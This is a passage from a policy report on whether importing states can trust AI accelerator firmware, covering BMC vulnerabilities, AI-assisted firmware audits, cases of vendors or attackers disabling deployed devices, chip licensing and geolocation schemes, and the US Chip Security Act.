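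In each case, an attacker with administrator access to the BMC could make it accept firmware containing code that Supermicro had not written. That code would then run every time the BMC started. Supermicro rated the last two flaws 7.2 out of 10 for severity and listed about 120 affected products, but knew of no malicious use.

A valid signature proves where firmware came from only if the device checks all the code it will run. Prompt updates would not have solved the problem either. An official who followed Supermicro's announcements through 2025 would have recorded the flaw as fixed, then fixed again. Because Binarly could read the code, it discovered that the check was still unsafe and that one of the intermediate fixes had removed safeguards added by an earlier one.

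Ivanov has two reservations about the final repair. First, Supermicro kept the same signing key, so the older, flawed versions still have valid signatures. Other checks now stop anyone from reinstalling them, but a new key would do so more reliably. Second, on one of the two boards Binarly examined, Supermicro put the new checks in the BMC's ordinary operating system rather than in the better protected environment where the existing ones ran. An intruder who already has full control of the BMC might be able to bypass the new checks.

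Supermicro also warns that some machines need a transition version before they can accept the fix. As with NVIDIA's intermediate packages, an operator that had frozen its firmware would need the vendor to keep supplying that version.

### Flaws that attackers have used

Attackers have already exploited other flaws in management controllers. Binarly's *Check Your BMC Firmware Twice* (2025) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had for the first time added a BMC flaw to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The flaw was in firmware from American Megatrends (AMI), whose BMC package NVIDIA's researchers had also analyzed.

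In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Moore (2026) recalls malicious code that the security firm Amnpardaz found in HPE's management controllers in 2021. The code could wipe the server's disks on command. When an administrator upgraded the firmware, it faked a successful upgrade and stayed in place. If a government had asked for a list of firmware versions, an infected controller could have reported the expected version.

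NVIDIA's DGX H100 depends on a baseboard management controller (BMC), and the company acknowledges that a BMC compromise can be difficult or impossible to detect. GPU attestation would not show whether the BMC had been compromised, because it does not cover the BMC.

### AI as a reader of firmware

Moore, who runs the network security company runZero, used AI models to examine management firmware. The project covered 282 versions from 40 vendors, mostly for BMCs. The team fully unpacked 168 of the versions using standard tools and no secret keys. It opened at least one version from 33 of the 40 vendors.

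The team then converted the programs back into something like source code and had AI models look for flaws. Researchers tried to disprove each suspected flaw, ran some of the firmware in simulation, and tested the most promising results on nine physical servers. They confirmed 123 findings, 23 of them critical or high severity. The affected vendors included Dell, HPE, Supermicro and two Chinese companies, Huawei and H3C.

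An attacker needs a valid login to exploit most of the flaws, but for products from three vendors, the team could gain administrator access without one. According to runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, an attacker could control or disrupt the BMC and use it to reach other machines. Before this work, Moore estimated that attackers without a password could take control of 2.0% of the management devices found in an internet scan. Counting the new flaws, the estimate rose to 22.9%. For a sample of companies' internal networks, it rose from 8.3% to 29.2%.

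The computing effort was modest for a government. The project's AI models processed 38 billion tokens (word fragments) in a month. Unpacking and analysis used only 1.9 billion of these, or about 7 million per firmware version, while measuring how many devices were exposed used half the total. NVIDIA releases new B200 firmware about every three months, so a national laboratory with similar tools might well keep up if it could open the files.

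Human checking was the harder part. Many of the 620 leads in one tally turned out to be known problems or false alarms, or could not be confirmed. The standard analysis software did not work on HPE's firmware until the team rebuilt the file by hand. Moore also gave the same piece of HPE code to eight AI models and compared their answers with a list of 12 weaknesses. All eight models found six of them, but two were each found by only one model. Some models also described safeguards that the code did not contain.

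A government should therefore be wary of a clean report from a single model. Newer models than those Moore tested in mid-2026 will probably miss less, but no list of discovered flaws can show that the code contains no others. The flaws may not reveal intent either. Several vendors had built the same secret key into every unit of a product, which would give anyone who extracted it access to many machines. The code may look the same whether such a key was a deliberate backdoor or a careless shortcut.

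Access to the source code does not guarantee that someone will find the flaws either. OpenBMC is open source, and Moore names NVIDIA among the companies that build on it. Yet *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a post on runZero's blog, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC on 15 September 2026, including one that let attackers bypass the login.

### What encryption still prevents

AI makes it much easier to understand firmware that a government can open, but it does not help with a properly encrypted file, which looks like random data. Moore did not explain why 114 of the 282 versions did not open fully, though encryption may account for some of them.

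NVIDIA encrypts the firmware of the DGX H100. A government that owns one could try to extract the decrypted code from inside the machine, but Gu and colleagues warn that opening a modern GPU package to probe its connections is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Encryption sometimes fails because a vendor has stored the key carelessly, and researchers worked out how to decrypt some Supermicro BMC firmware in 2019, but an audit programme could not count on such mistakes.

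The GSP images are worth examining early because they come with the driver and are stored on the server's disk, where an operator can copy them. They are signed, but signing does not encrypt the code. An official could quickly find out how much of each image is readable by trying to unpack it. If most of it is, AI-assisted analysis could give a government its first independent view of the GPU's control firmware. If NVIDIA has encrypted the important parts, the government would need either the key or the source code from NVIDIA.

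## What happened when machines already sold could be changed from outside

Analyzing firmware can reveal what someone could do to a machine, but not whether anyone would. Four cases between 2021 and 2025 give some evidence of how vendors and intruders have used their access to machines customers already owned. Only one case involves an NVIDIA chip, in a gaming card.

### A speed limit that NVIDIA removed by accident

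In early 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying graphics cards in bulk, NVIDIA sold its new gaming card, the GeForce RTX 3060, with a limit that roughly halved its speed when mining Ethereum. According to *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter*, NVIDIA told the magazine PC Gamer that users could not remove the limit, because of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware.

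Reports soon appeared that miners had beaten the limit. Tyson (2021) explains in *Nvidia GeForce 470.05 driver kills RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* that some were wrong because the miners had been producing a different currency. Then the Japanese site PC Watch confirmed a method that seemed to need both a modified driver and modified firmware. The German site HardwareLuxx tested several combinations and found a simpler method, which bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* describes. Owners only had to install version 470.05 of NVIDIA's own driver, a test release for developers, without changing the card's firmware.

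An NVIDIA driver raised the RTX 3060's mining speed from 25 million calculations per second to between 45 and 50 million, Notebookcheck reported. An NVIDIA spokesman told TechRadar that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that the company had withdrawn it (*Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*). Copies remained available for download.

This is the best-established of the four cases, because independent testers measured the effect and the vendor confirmed the cause. It is also the closest precedent for a limit on computing that depends on a vendor's code. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* concludes that such protection is only as strong as its weakest link. Here the weakest link was NVIDIA's own release process, so signatures and start-up checks could not help.

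An exporting state that wanted NVIDIA to limit accelerators abroad would face the same risk. One faulty driver release could remove the limit, and customers who preferred their machines without it would have good reason to freeze them on that driver and refuse the next one.

An importing state might worry about the opposite change, a driver that slows certain work. The RTX 3060 shows that NVIDIA could make a chip's speed depend on the type of calculation, and that a new driver alone could change that speed. However, NVIDIA had announced the RTX 3060's limit, and the driver that changed it affected only cards whose owners chose to install it.

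### A Chinese bus in a Norwegian mine

Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses in 2025, taking them inside a mountain to cut them off from outside signals. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old model from VDL, a Dutch one.

Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* gives these results:

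- Yutong could send software updates directly to each of its buses and run diagnostics on them. The VDL bus had no such function.
- Yutong's access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply, through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card.
- The buses' cameras were not connected to the internet.
- An update platform that Yutong and other companies used had security flaws, which its provider has since fixed.

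Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. Some news reports went further, including a Fortune (2025) story that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off". Ruter reported that Yutong had access that would make this possible, but not that anyone had stopped a bus this way or that Yutong had ever misused its access.

Yutong denies that its updates can affect control of the vehicle. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company says it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, displays and diagnostics. This is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the battery and power supply, but Ruter's summary lacks the technical detail needed to settle the matter. The difference between the two buses is also weak evidence that country of origin matters,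 because the Dutch bus was an older model.

Ruter was optimistic about a remedy. The Yutong bus's critical systems had only one connection to the outside world, so Ruter could easily isolate the bus. It could also delay incoming updates to examine them before they reached the bus, and it was already putting such measures in place.

Breivik, of the transport technology association ITS Norway, and Tjomsland, of the University of South-Eastern Norway, are more doubtful in *ITS Norway mener* (2026). They write that the manufacturer controls and encrypts the update process, and that outsiders have no open access to it. If so, Ruter may be able to hold back an update without being able to read it.

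They also point out that Ruter's team did not show that an operator can solve the problem by taking out the SIM card, although this is a popular belief. The team only suggested isolating the communications module that contains the card. A bus may also receive signals by Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or satellite, or through a SIM built into a chip where it is hard to find. Breivik and Tjomsland expected further tests in autumn 2026.

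The buses are still on the road. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo* reported in August 2026 that 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses came from China and that Oslo had ordered 76 more. Norway's government has concentrated on future purchases. Its proposals include security guidance for public buyers and an exemption from the zero-emission rule where security requires it, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Frykter at utenlandske busser kan true norsk sikkerhet* (2026). Responses were due by 19 November 2026. Hemmer-Hansen's *Norske forskere kørte en kinesisk elbus ind i en nedlagt mine* (2026) reported that Movia, Denmark's largest public transport company, also plans to tighten its security because of the test.

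### Solar inverters that stopped working

An inverter turns the direct current from solar panels into the alternating current that homes and power grids use. In late 2024, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the US, the UK and Pakistan and displayed a message (BornCity, *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*). It is unclear how many were affected.

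The cause seems to have been a dispute about where Deye's products could be sold. The message on the screen directed owners to Sol-Ark, an American company. According to *Photovoltaics*, Sol-Ark told heise online that the inverters were Deye-branded units sold in the US and Puerto Rico without authorisation, and that it had no control over Deye's actions. Deye advised owners to contact it or their vendor to obtain regulatory approval. Sol-Ark offered owners equivalent inverters at a reduced price until the end of the year.

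Deye very probably disabled the machines, but the evidence is weaker than for the RTX 3060. BornCity, a technology blog, infers from Sol-Ark's statement that Deye disabled them over the internet and that inverters without a connection kept working. These accounts do not establish whether Deye sent a command, installed new firmware, or used a function built into the inverters at the factory. A rule requiring notice of every firmware update would not cover a command, and a list of firmware versions would be the same before and after one.

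These owners lost their machines without any government having to be involved. Some buyers also get accelerators through unauthorised resellers, and a country whose operators bought them that way could expect little help from the vendor if the hardware stopped working.

Another report about inverters deserves less weight because nobody else can check its claim. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* relays a Reuters story that people had found undocumented devices inside Chinese-made equipment, but Reuters' sources did not name the manufacturers or say how many products were involved.

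### Lithuania's restriction on remote access

Lithuania's parliament adopted a law against remote access to power plants on 12 November 2024, by 79 votes to one with six abstentions. The energy ministry had presented the bill in October, so it was not a response to the Deye case. LRT's *Lithuania passes law to block Chinese access to solar and wind farm* (2024) reports that the law covers solar farms, wind farms and batteries larger than 100 kilowatts. The ministry counted more than 1,000 solar and wind farms of that size, some with Chinese control systems.

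The law bars manufacturers from countries that Lithuania's security strategy lists as threats, including China, from remotely changing a plant's power settings or switching it on or off (pv magazine, 2024). It does not ban Chinese equipment or require anyone to remove it. pv Europe's *Lithuania takes the lead on cybersecurity in solar* adds that the law restricts remote access for updates and maintenance only where no third party is involved. A manufacturer can therefore still supply an update, but only through a third party. In accelerator terms, Lithuania is trying to replace pushed updates with fetched ones.

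According to ESMC, a lobby group for European solar manufacturers, grid operators enforce the requirements because they are not allowed to connect a plant that doesn't comply. New plants had to comply from 1 May 2025 and existing ones a year later.

Many owners were slow to act. Plants above the threshold had until 31 May 2026 to submit security declarations. A few days before the deadline, the company that collects them had received only 400, which it considered low, according to *Sertifikatų negavusių elektrinių savininkams liko kelios dienos* (Kapsevičius, 2026). The energy regulator promised "proportionate measures". By early June, grid operators had the power to disconnect plants that did not comply, according to *Lithuania's grid operators can now disconnect solar plants without cybersecurity measures* (2026). The declarations also rely on the owner's word that the access is closed.

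The European Union has gone further and decided to phase out Chinese inverters. In September 2026 the European Commission refused to delay the phase-out, as Euronews' *EU rejects calls to delay phase-out of Chinese power inverters* (2026) reported.

### An intruder in Viasat's management network

Viasat, an American company, sells satellite broadband in Europe through its KA-SAT network. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attacker cut off tens of thousands of customers' modems. BTW Media notes that the UK, the EU and the US blamed Russia.

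Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) describes the attack as follows:

1. The attacker got in through a VPN appliance, a device for remote access, that someone had configured wrongly.
2. From there the attacker reached the trusted part of the network that staff used to manage the system.
3. Shortly after 3:00 UTC, modems in Ukraine began to send floods of malicious traffic, which made it hard for other modems to stay online.
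4. The attacker sent legitimate management commands to a large number of modems at once. The commands overwrote important data in the modems' permanent memory.
5. From about 4:15, large numbers of modems across Europe dropped off the network within some 45 minutes. They did not return.

Viasat found no sign that the attacker had altered firmware images or used the normal update process. A signature check on new firmware would not have stopped the attack, because the attacker didn't need to install any. A freeze would not have stopped it either. Security researcher Ruben Santamarta (Reversemode, 2022) examined a working modem whose firmware seemed to date from late 2017.

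Santamarta also copied the memory of an attacked modem and compared the two copies. The comparison clearly showed the damage, which independently confirms what happened to the modems but not how the attacker got in. Aerospace America reports that Viasat, Santamarta and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University agree about the VPN. But the laboratory worked from public information, so its agreement may partly reflect Viasat's account.

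Recovery was slow. Some modems could receive a repair over the air, but others needed a factory reset, and Viasat found it quicker to replace those. By the end of March it had shipped nearly 30,000 new modems to distributors.

Viasat owned the network, but a subsidiary of the French satellite company Eutelsat operated the affected part on its behalf. A government that wanted to know who could send commands to modems on its territory would have had to ask about both companies. Its citizens dealt with neither directly, because local distributors sold the service.

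### How far these cases apply to accelerators

An AI cluster has equivalents for some of the routes in these cases, but operators have more control over most of them.

| Machine | Route from outside | Nearest equivalent in a cluster | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 | Driver that the owner installs | GPU driver, with the control firmware it carries | Test, postpone or refuse it |
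| Yutong bus | Manufacturer's mobile connection | Any remote support link to the vendor | Block it |
| Deye inverter | Apparently the manufacturer's internet connection | Any remote support link to the vendor | Block it |
| Viasat modem | Operator's own management network | Network that connects the BMCs | Guard it, but not easily do without it |

The buses and inverters are designed to connect to their makers because they are scattered over roads and rooftops, and remote updates save a trip to each one. Accelerators sit together in a building where the operator controls the cables, and under NVIDIA's instructions the operator's staff get the firmware themselves. A domestic operator can therefore block links to the vendor and keep computing. It would lose some conveniences, including direct access to the online services that NVIDIA's attestation tools use to check certificates. If a foreign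 company runs the cluster, however, its head office may need a separate connection, which would stay open even if links to the vendor were blocked.

The danger from the management network applies much more directly to AI clusters, because an attacker who reached a cluster's BMCs could do similar damage. NVIDIA's advice to keep BMCs on a separate network is sound, but Viasat's management network was separate too, and the attacker got in through one badly configured device.

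Blocking a connection also doesn't stop functions already in the firmware. The fault that made B200 accelerators hang after 60 days needed no outside signal. Disconnection could even stop a machine from working. The offline Deye inverters reportedly kept running, but under the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, firmware needs occasional authorisation, so an accelerator cut off from its vendor would stop unless the operator had another way to deliver the authorisation.

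Most countries have few large AI clusters and could send an inspector to each, whereas Lithuania had to gather declarations from the owners of more than 1,000 plants. Replacing disabled accelerators would be harder than replacing modems, however. Viasat could replace its customers' modems within weeks, but a country that lost the use of its accelerators would have to buy scarce and expensive machines, perhaps with an export licence from the very state it suspected.

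None of the four cases documents a vendor secretly altering AI accelerators after selling them, and China's allegations about NVIDIA's H20 chip concern what the chip might be able to do. The cases also came to light in ways that a secret change might not. Miners measured their earnings, a screen displayed a message, and thousands of people lost their internet connection. Ruter found Yutong's access only by looking for it.

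## What the official record shows: the H20 inquiry and the Chip Security Act

In 2025, governments began to argue openly about whether the United States might use exported AI chips to control or track their owners. US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to detect the smuggling of advanced chips to countries such as China. Less than three months later, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA and asked whether the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, had a backdoor. The regulator raised two possible functions, remote shutdown and location tracking. These work differently, and remote shutdown is a much greater threat to an importing state.

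### A licence that runs out

A firmware update could give an exporting state a way to shut down chips that have already left the country. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a simple version of "offline licensing", in which a chip refuses to work unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The licence is a small file that an operator could request by email and load by hand, so the chip does not need an internet connection.

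Each file contains an allowance of clock cycles (the ticks that pace a chip's work), the identity of one chip, and a licence number. The regulator signs the file with its own secret key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, where the vendor's signature protects it from alteration. The chip then works as follows:

1. Secure boot checks that the vendor signed the firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence that names this chip, has a valid signature from the regulator, and has a higher number than any licence the chip has used before.
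3. If it finds none, it asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If it finds one, it records the number permanently and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles. On a chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles per second, it would last about a week:

$$\frac{10^{15}}{1.5 \times 10^{9}} \approx 667{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 7.7 \text{ days}$$

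The licence therefore runs out with use rather than on a set date. In this version, a chip that loses power also loses its remaining allowance. NVIDIA's update procedure for the B200 ends with disconnecting all the power supplies, so each chip would need a new licence after every firmware update.

The design needs rollback protection, because otherwise an owner could reinstall the older firmware and ignore the licences. Petrie wants owners to advance the rollback counter when they install the new firmware, and to prove through attestation that they have done so.

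The chip also needs somewhere safe to record used licences. Petrie suggests the same kind of one-way memory that holds the rollback counter, but thinks only tens or hundreds of bits may be free. If a chip had room for 100 licences and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. Alternatively, the chip could create a new request every time it starts and wait for the regulator to sign it. This needs less memory but makes the operator depend on the regulator to respond quickly.

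Petrie estimates that a vendor could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. The task is probably simpler than building NVIDIA's mining limit for the RTX 3060, because the chip does not have to tell one type of work from another. NVIDIA's product brief indicates that the H100 has secure boot and rollback protection. However, Petrie made these estimates without access to NVIDIA's designs, and there is no public evidence that anyone has put such firmware on a commercial accelerator.

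Petrie's design aims to prevent cheap attacks that work on thousands of chips at once, but it would not stop every attack. Attackers with physical access to a chip might tamper with the meter, and anyone who stole the regulator's key could issue licences. A single flawed release would also remain usable on every chip whose counter had not moved past it.

The worst feature for an importing state is that the regulator can stop a cluster by not issuing more licences. A cautious government might tell its operators to stockpile them, but Petrie treats stockpiling as an attack and suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more.

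### Getting the update onto chips already sold

A vendor can load the new firmware on new chips at the factory. The owner of an existing chip already has firmware that works without a licence, and would gain nothing by replacing it. Petrie suggests three ways to change that.

A government could require the update by law. A US law would apply to NVIDIA and American cloud companies, but not to a foreign ministry that runs its own cluster. That ministry could choose not to download the update from NVIDIA's support portal.

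The exporting state could instead make the update a condition of future sales. Under Petrie's version, a customer that did not update would lose its "presumption of approval", its favoured status when it applies for export licences. This is probably the strongest of the three, because most countries that own AI clusters want to buy more chips. It also requires no power over the importing state's territory.

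The third suggestion is to tie the update to the warranty. This would matter most to operators of new machines, which are also the most valuable.

A vendor could also combine the restriction with repairs that operators need, an option Petrie does not discuss. The B200's GPU tray accepts only a complete package, so an operator that wanted the fix for the 60-day fault had to install everything else in the same release. Nothing suggests that NVIDIA has used its packages this way. A freeze would protect a country from all these methods, but only for as long as it could do without new chips, warranty repairs and security fixes.

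### Measuring distance by delay

A location check can be much less intrusive. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with the secret key built into it and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

$$d \le \frac{c\,(t - p)}{2}$$

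Here $d$ is the distance, $c$ is the speed of light (about 300 km per millisecond), $t$ is the measured time, and $p$ is the shortest time the chip could take to produce its signature.

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's answer after 12 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 2 to sign it. The signal then spent at most 10 milliseconds travelling, or 5 in each direction, so even at the speed of light the chip is no more than 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third slower in ordinary optical fibre, so the likely limit is 1,000 km. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore.

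| Travel time, both ways | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in ordinary fibre | Is Shenzhen ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal used ordinary fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | No |

A slow reply proves very little, because a chip in Singapore might take 30 milliseconds to respond if the network was busy or the route was indirect. The check can therefore show that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is in China. To be useful, it needs landmarks fairly close to the clusters and a good figure for the signing time, since each millisecond of error in that figure changes the distance limit by 150 km.

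A smuggler could not pass the check by using an ordinary computer in Singapore to forward the request to a chip in Shenzhen, because the signal would still have to make the longer trip. But if the smuggler extracted the chip's secret key, the computer in Singapore could respond by itself, because the check locates the key rather than the chip.

The result is too coarse to identify a building. A circle with a radius of 1,000 km around Singapore includes all of Peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra. The exchange also does not reveal what the chip is computing and cannot stop the computation. The main intrusion is that the cluster has to respond to an outside server.

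The method may not need new firmware. Chips that support attestation already have a secret key and can sign reports, so software on the server might be able to handle the rest. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) assumes a firmware upgrade, which it classes as a well-defined technical task, unlike the harder political work of enforcing export controls. Officials in an importing state can read the server software if the vendor publishes the source code, but they would have to take a firmware update on trust.

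### From the Senate bill to the summons

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the *Chip Security Act* in the U.S. Senate on 8 May 2025. Within 180 days of becoming law, the bill would have required advanced AI chips to have a mechanism for verifying their location before they were exported, moved from one foreign country to another, or transferred to someone else within one.

In addition to its provisions on location, the bill directed the Department of Commerce to study ways of checking what work a chip was doing, and "methods to modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. If the department found additional mechanisms appropriate, it would have to require them. A week later, four Republicans and four Democrats, including Bill Foster of Illinois, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

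Meanwhile, the United States and China had begun bargaining over the H20. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to sell the chip to China, which in effect stopped sales. In mid-July NVIDIA announced that the government had promised to grant licences.

On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned NVIDIA. In a short public notice, the CAC alleged that the company's chips had serious security problems. It gave two grounds: US lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking functions, and American AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The CAC told NVIDIA to explain the risk of backdoors in the H20 and to submit supporting documents.

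The first ground was accurate and can be checked against the bill. The CAC named no expert and cited no document to support the second. It also published no firmware analysis, network traffic recordings or test results, although Chinese companies had bought large numbers of H20s that its engineers could have examined. No public finding appears to have followed.

The dates also weaken the allegation. NVIDIA had been selling the H20 since 2024, so a bill from May 2025 that had not become law could not explain a backdoor in chips already in China. The bill better supports a different worry, that an American law might one day require NVIDIA to add something through an update. The clause about modifying illegally acquired chips made that worry reasonable. The clause concerned smuggled chips, and NVIDIA sold the H20 to China openly, but a state that can order one kind of modification may be able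 to order another.

### NVIDIA's denial

NVIDIA replied the same day that its chips contain no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, published a longer statement that also denied kill switches and spyware.

Reber was also responding to US policymakers. He argued that a kill switch would be a single point of failure that hackers and hostile states would try to exploit, and compared it to the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s US scheme to give the government access to encrypted calls. He distinguished such controls from optional software that the user runs, such as a lost-phone finder.

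The denial deserves some weight because it is specific and NVIDIA would lose a great deal if it were proved false. But nobody outside the company can fully confirm it without the firmware's source code, and it describes the chips as they were in August 2025. NVIDIA opposed mandatory controls, but it could not promise to disobey a future law requiring them.

### H20 and H200 sales afterwards

China responded by discouraging purchases rather than publishing a ruling. In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Later that month, news reports said NVIDIA had asked suppliers to pause production of the chip. In September, the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another NVIDIA chip made for China.

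In December 2025, President Trump announced that the US would allow sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers, and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told customs officers the H200 was not permitted. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch of several hundred thousand for large technology companies.

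This is hard to reconcile with a firm belief that NVIDIA can switch its chips off from abroad. It fits better with an attempt to gain leverage and encourage companies to buy domestic chips. But Chinese officials may also have judged that private companies could bear a risk that government agencies could not, which would be sensible even without proof of a backdoor.

### How the bill changed

A revised draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July 2025, began to soften the bill about two weeks before the CAC's summons. It struck out the study of ways to modify chips and added the first clause about kill switches. In June 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a later text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an addition to the annual defence bill.

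| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | Text offered in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Verify the chip's location | Verify the chip's location | Verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip |
| Deadline after enactment | 180 days | One year | One year, with a report at 210 days and proposed rules at 270 |
| Mechanisms named | None | Site audits, company certifications, location pings, others | Site audits, company certifications, location pings, others |
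| Is new firmware required? | Not expressly | No | No |
| Study of ways to modify smuggled chips | Yes | Removed | Not included |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them | Bill does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

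The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version between the last two on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' bill-tracking page, *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, argued in its announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), that a country that exports advanced AI chips needs confidence that they will not reach the Chinese military.

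The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), allows for $12 million of spending from 2026 to 2031 and ten more full-time staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that handles export licences. The new staff would mostly write rules, process applications and prepare reports. Ten people could not also regularly inspect the world's AI clusters, so much of the checking would fall to exporters and operators.

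Some people think the bill is now too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the committee's version refers to "periodic" inspections, which would give a smuggler time to move chips around unless the inspectors came unannounced. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the law took effect. The Senate bill of May 2025 would have allowed three years. Rehman has no legal training, but the bill's deadlines support the calculation.

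### What the June text would have meant for an importing state

Under the June text, an exporter could comply without changing any firmware. The bill names three methods. Inspectors could count the chips on site, or the company could certify that it still has them all, which the bill calls an "attestation" even though the statement comes from the company and not from a chip. The third method is a ping to a landmark server, which could use either software or firmware. Commerce could also accept other methods and set different requirements for different regions and companies.

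Certification would suit American cloud companies best, because the text ties it to a US-headquartered company that keeps continuous control of the chips from operation to disposal. Commerce could also accept a certificate from another organisation it considered reliable, but the wording does not make clear whether a foreign operator could meet the same condition. A country that had built its own cluster to depend less on American companies might therefore be more likely to face site visits or pings.

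The clause on kill switches offers limited protection because it does not ban them. It provides only that nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a mechanism that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, and gives kill switches and geofencing (which makes a device stop working outside a permitted area) as examples. The text expressly preserves Commerce's other powers under export law, and a vendor could still add such a function voluntarily. A state that wanted a guarantee would need a clause that forbade Commerce from requiring these functions and vendors from adding them.

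The duty also applies mainly to chips that are being exported or transferred. An accelerator already in Singapore would not need a new mechanism if it stayed with the same owner. If the owner sold it to another Singaporean company, however, the sale might count as an in-country transfer and trigger the requirement. Commerce could separately verify the ownership and location of chips exported earlier, and keep a record of where each one was and who used it.

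This record could leave the US government with a better register of the accelerators in an importing country than the country's own government has, which might be the most awkward part for that country. A domestic rule requiring operators to report their chips would at least give its government an equally good register.

### The December 2026 defence bill

Supporters attached the proposal to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. In July 2026, the Senate's managers planned to include it in their version with two other chip measures, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article reposted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks. One of these would give Congress more say over sales to China, and the other would press US allies to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. China's government called the measures a threat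 to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

In December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate committee responsible for export controls, backed the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had appeared before Congress and denied sharing sensitive information. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) attributes much of the measures' momentum to bipartisan criticism over whether NVIDIA's leaders had complied with export law.

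The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) came out on 8 December. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the bill runs to more than 4,000 pages, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, and might go to a House vote that week. A former White House official told them that it would also ban exports of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months.

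Their report leaves out which tracking methods would count and whether the clause on kill switches remains. These details had already changed several times, so an importing state should check the wording that Congress passes and not rely on the June text. Even then, it would not know how the rules would work in practice until Commerce wrote them.

### Whether the mandates are feasible

The American chip industry opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". He warned that rushing to require them could undermine global trust in American chips. NVIDIA is a member of the association.

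Representative Foster gives a different account of NVIDIA's position. In November 2026, he told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately accepted that the company could implement the safeguards. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays his summary of their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". He acknowledged that they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

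Foster sponsors the bill, so he has an interest in showing that it can work, and no document or second witness supports his account. Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable, though, because the service could show which country a customer's chips are in. NVIDIA confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the technology could prevent smuggling.

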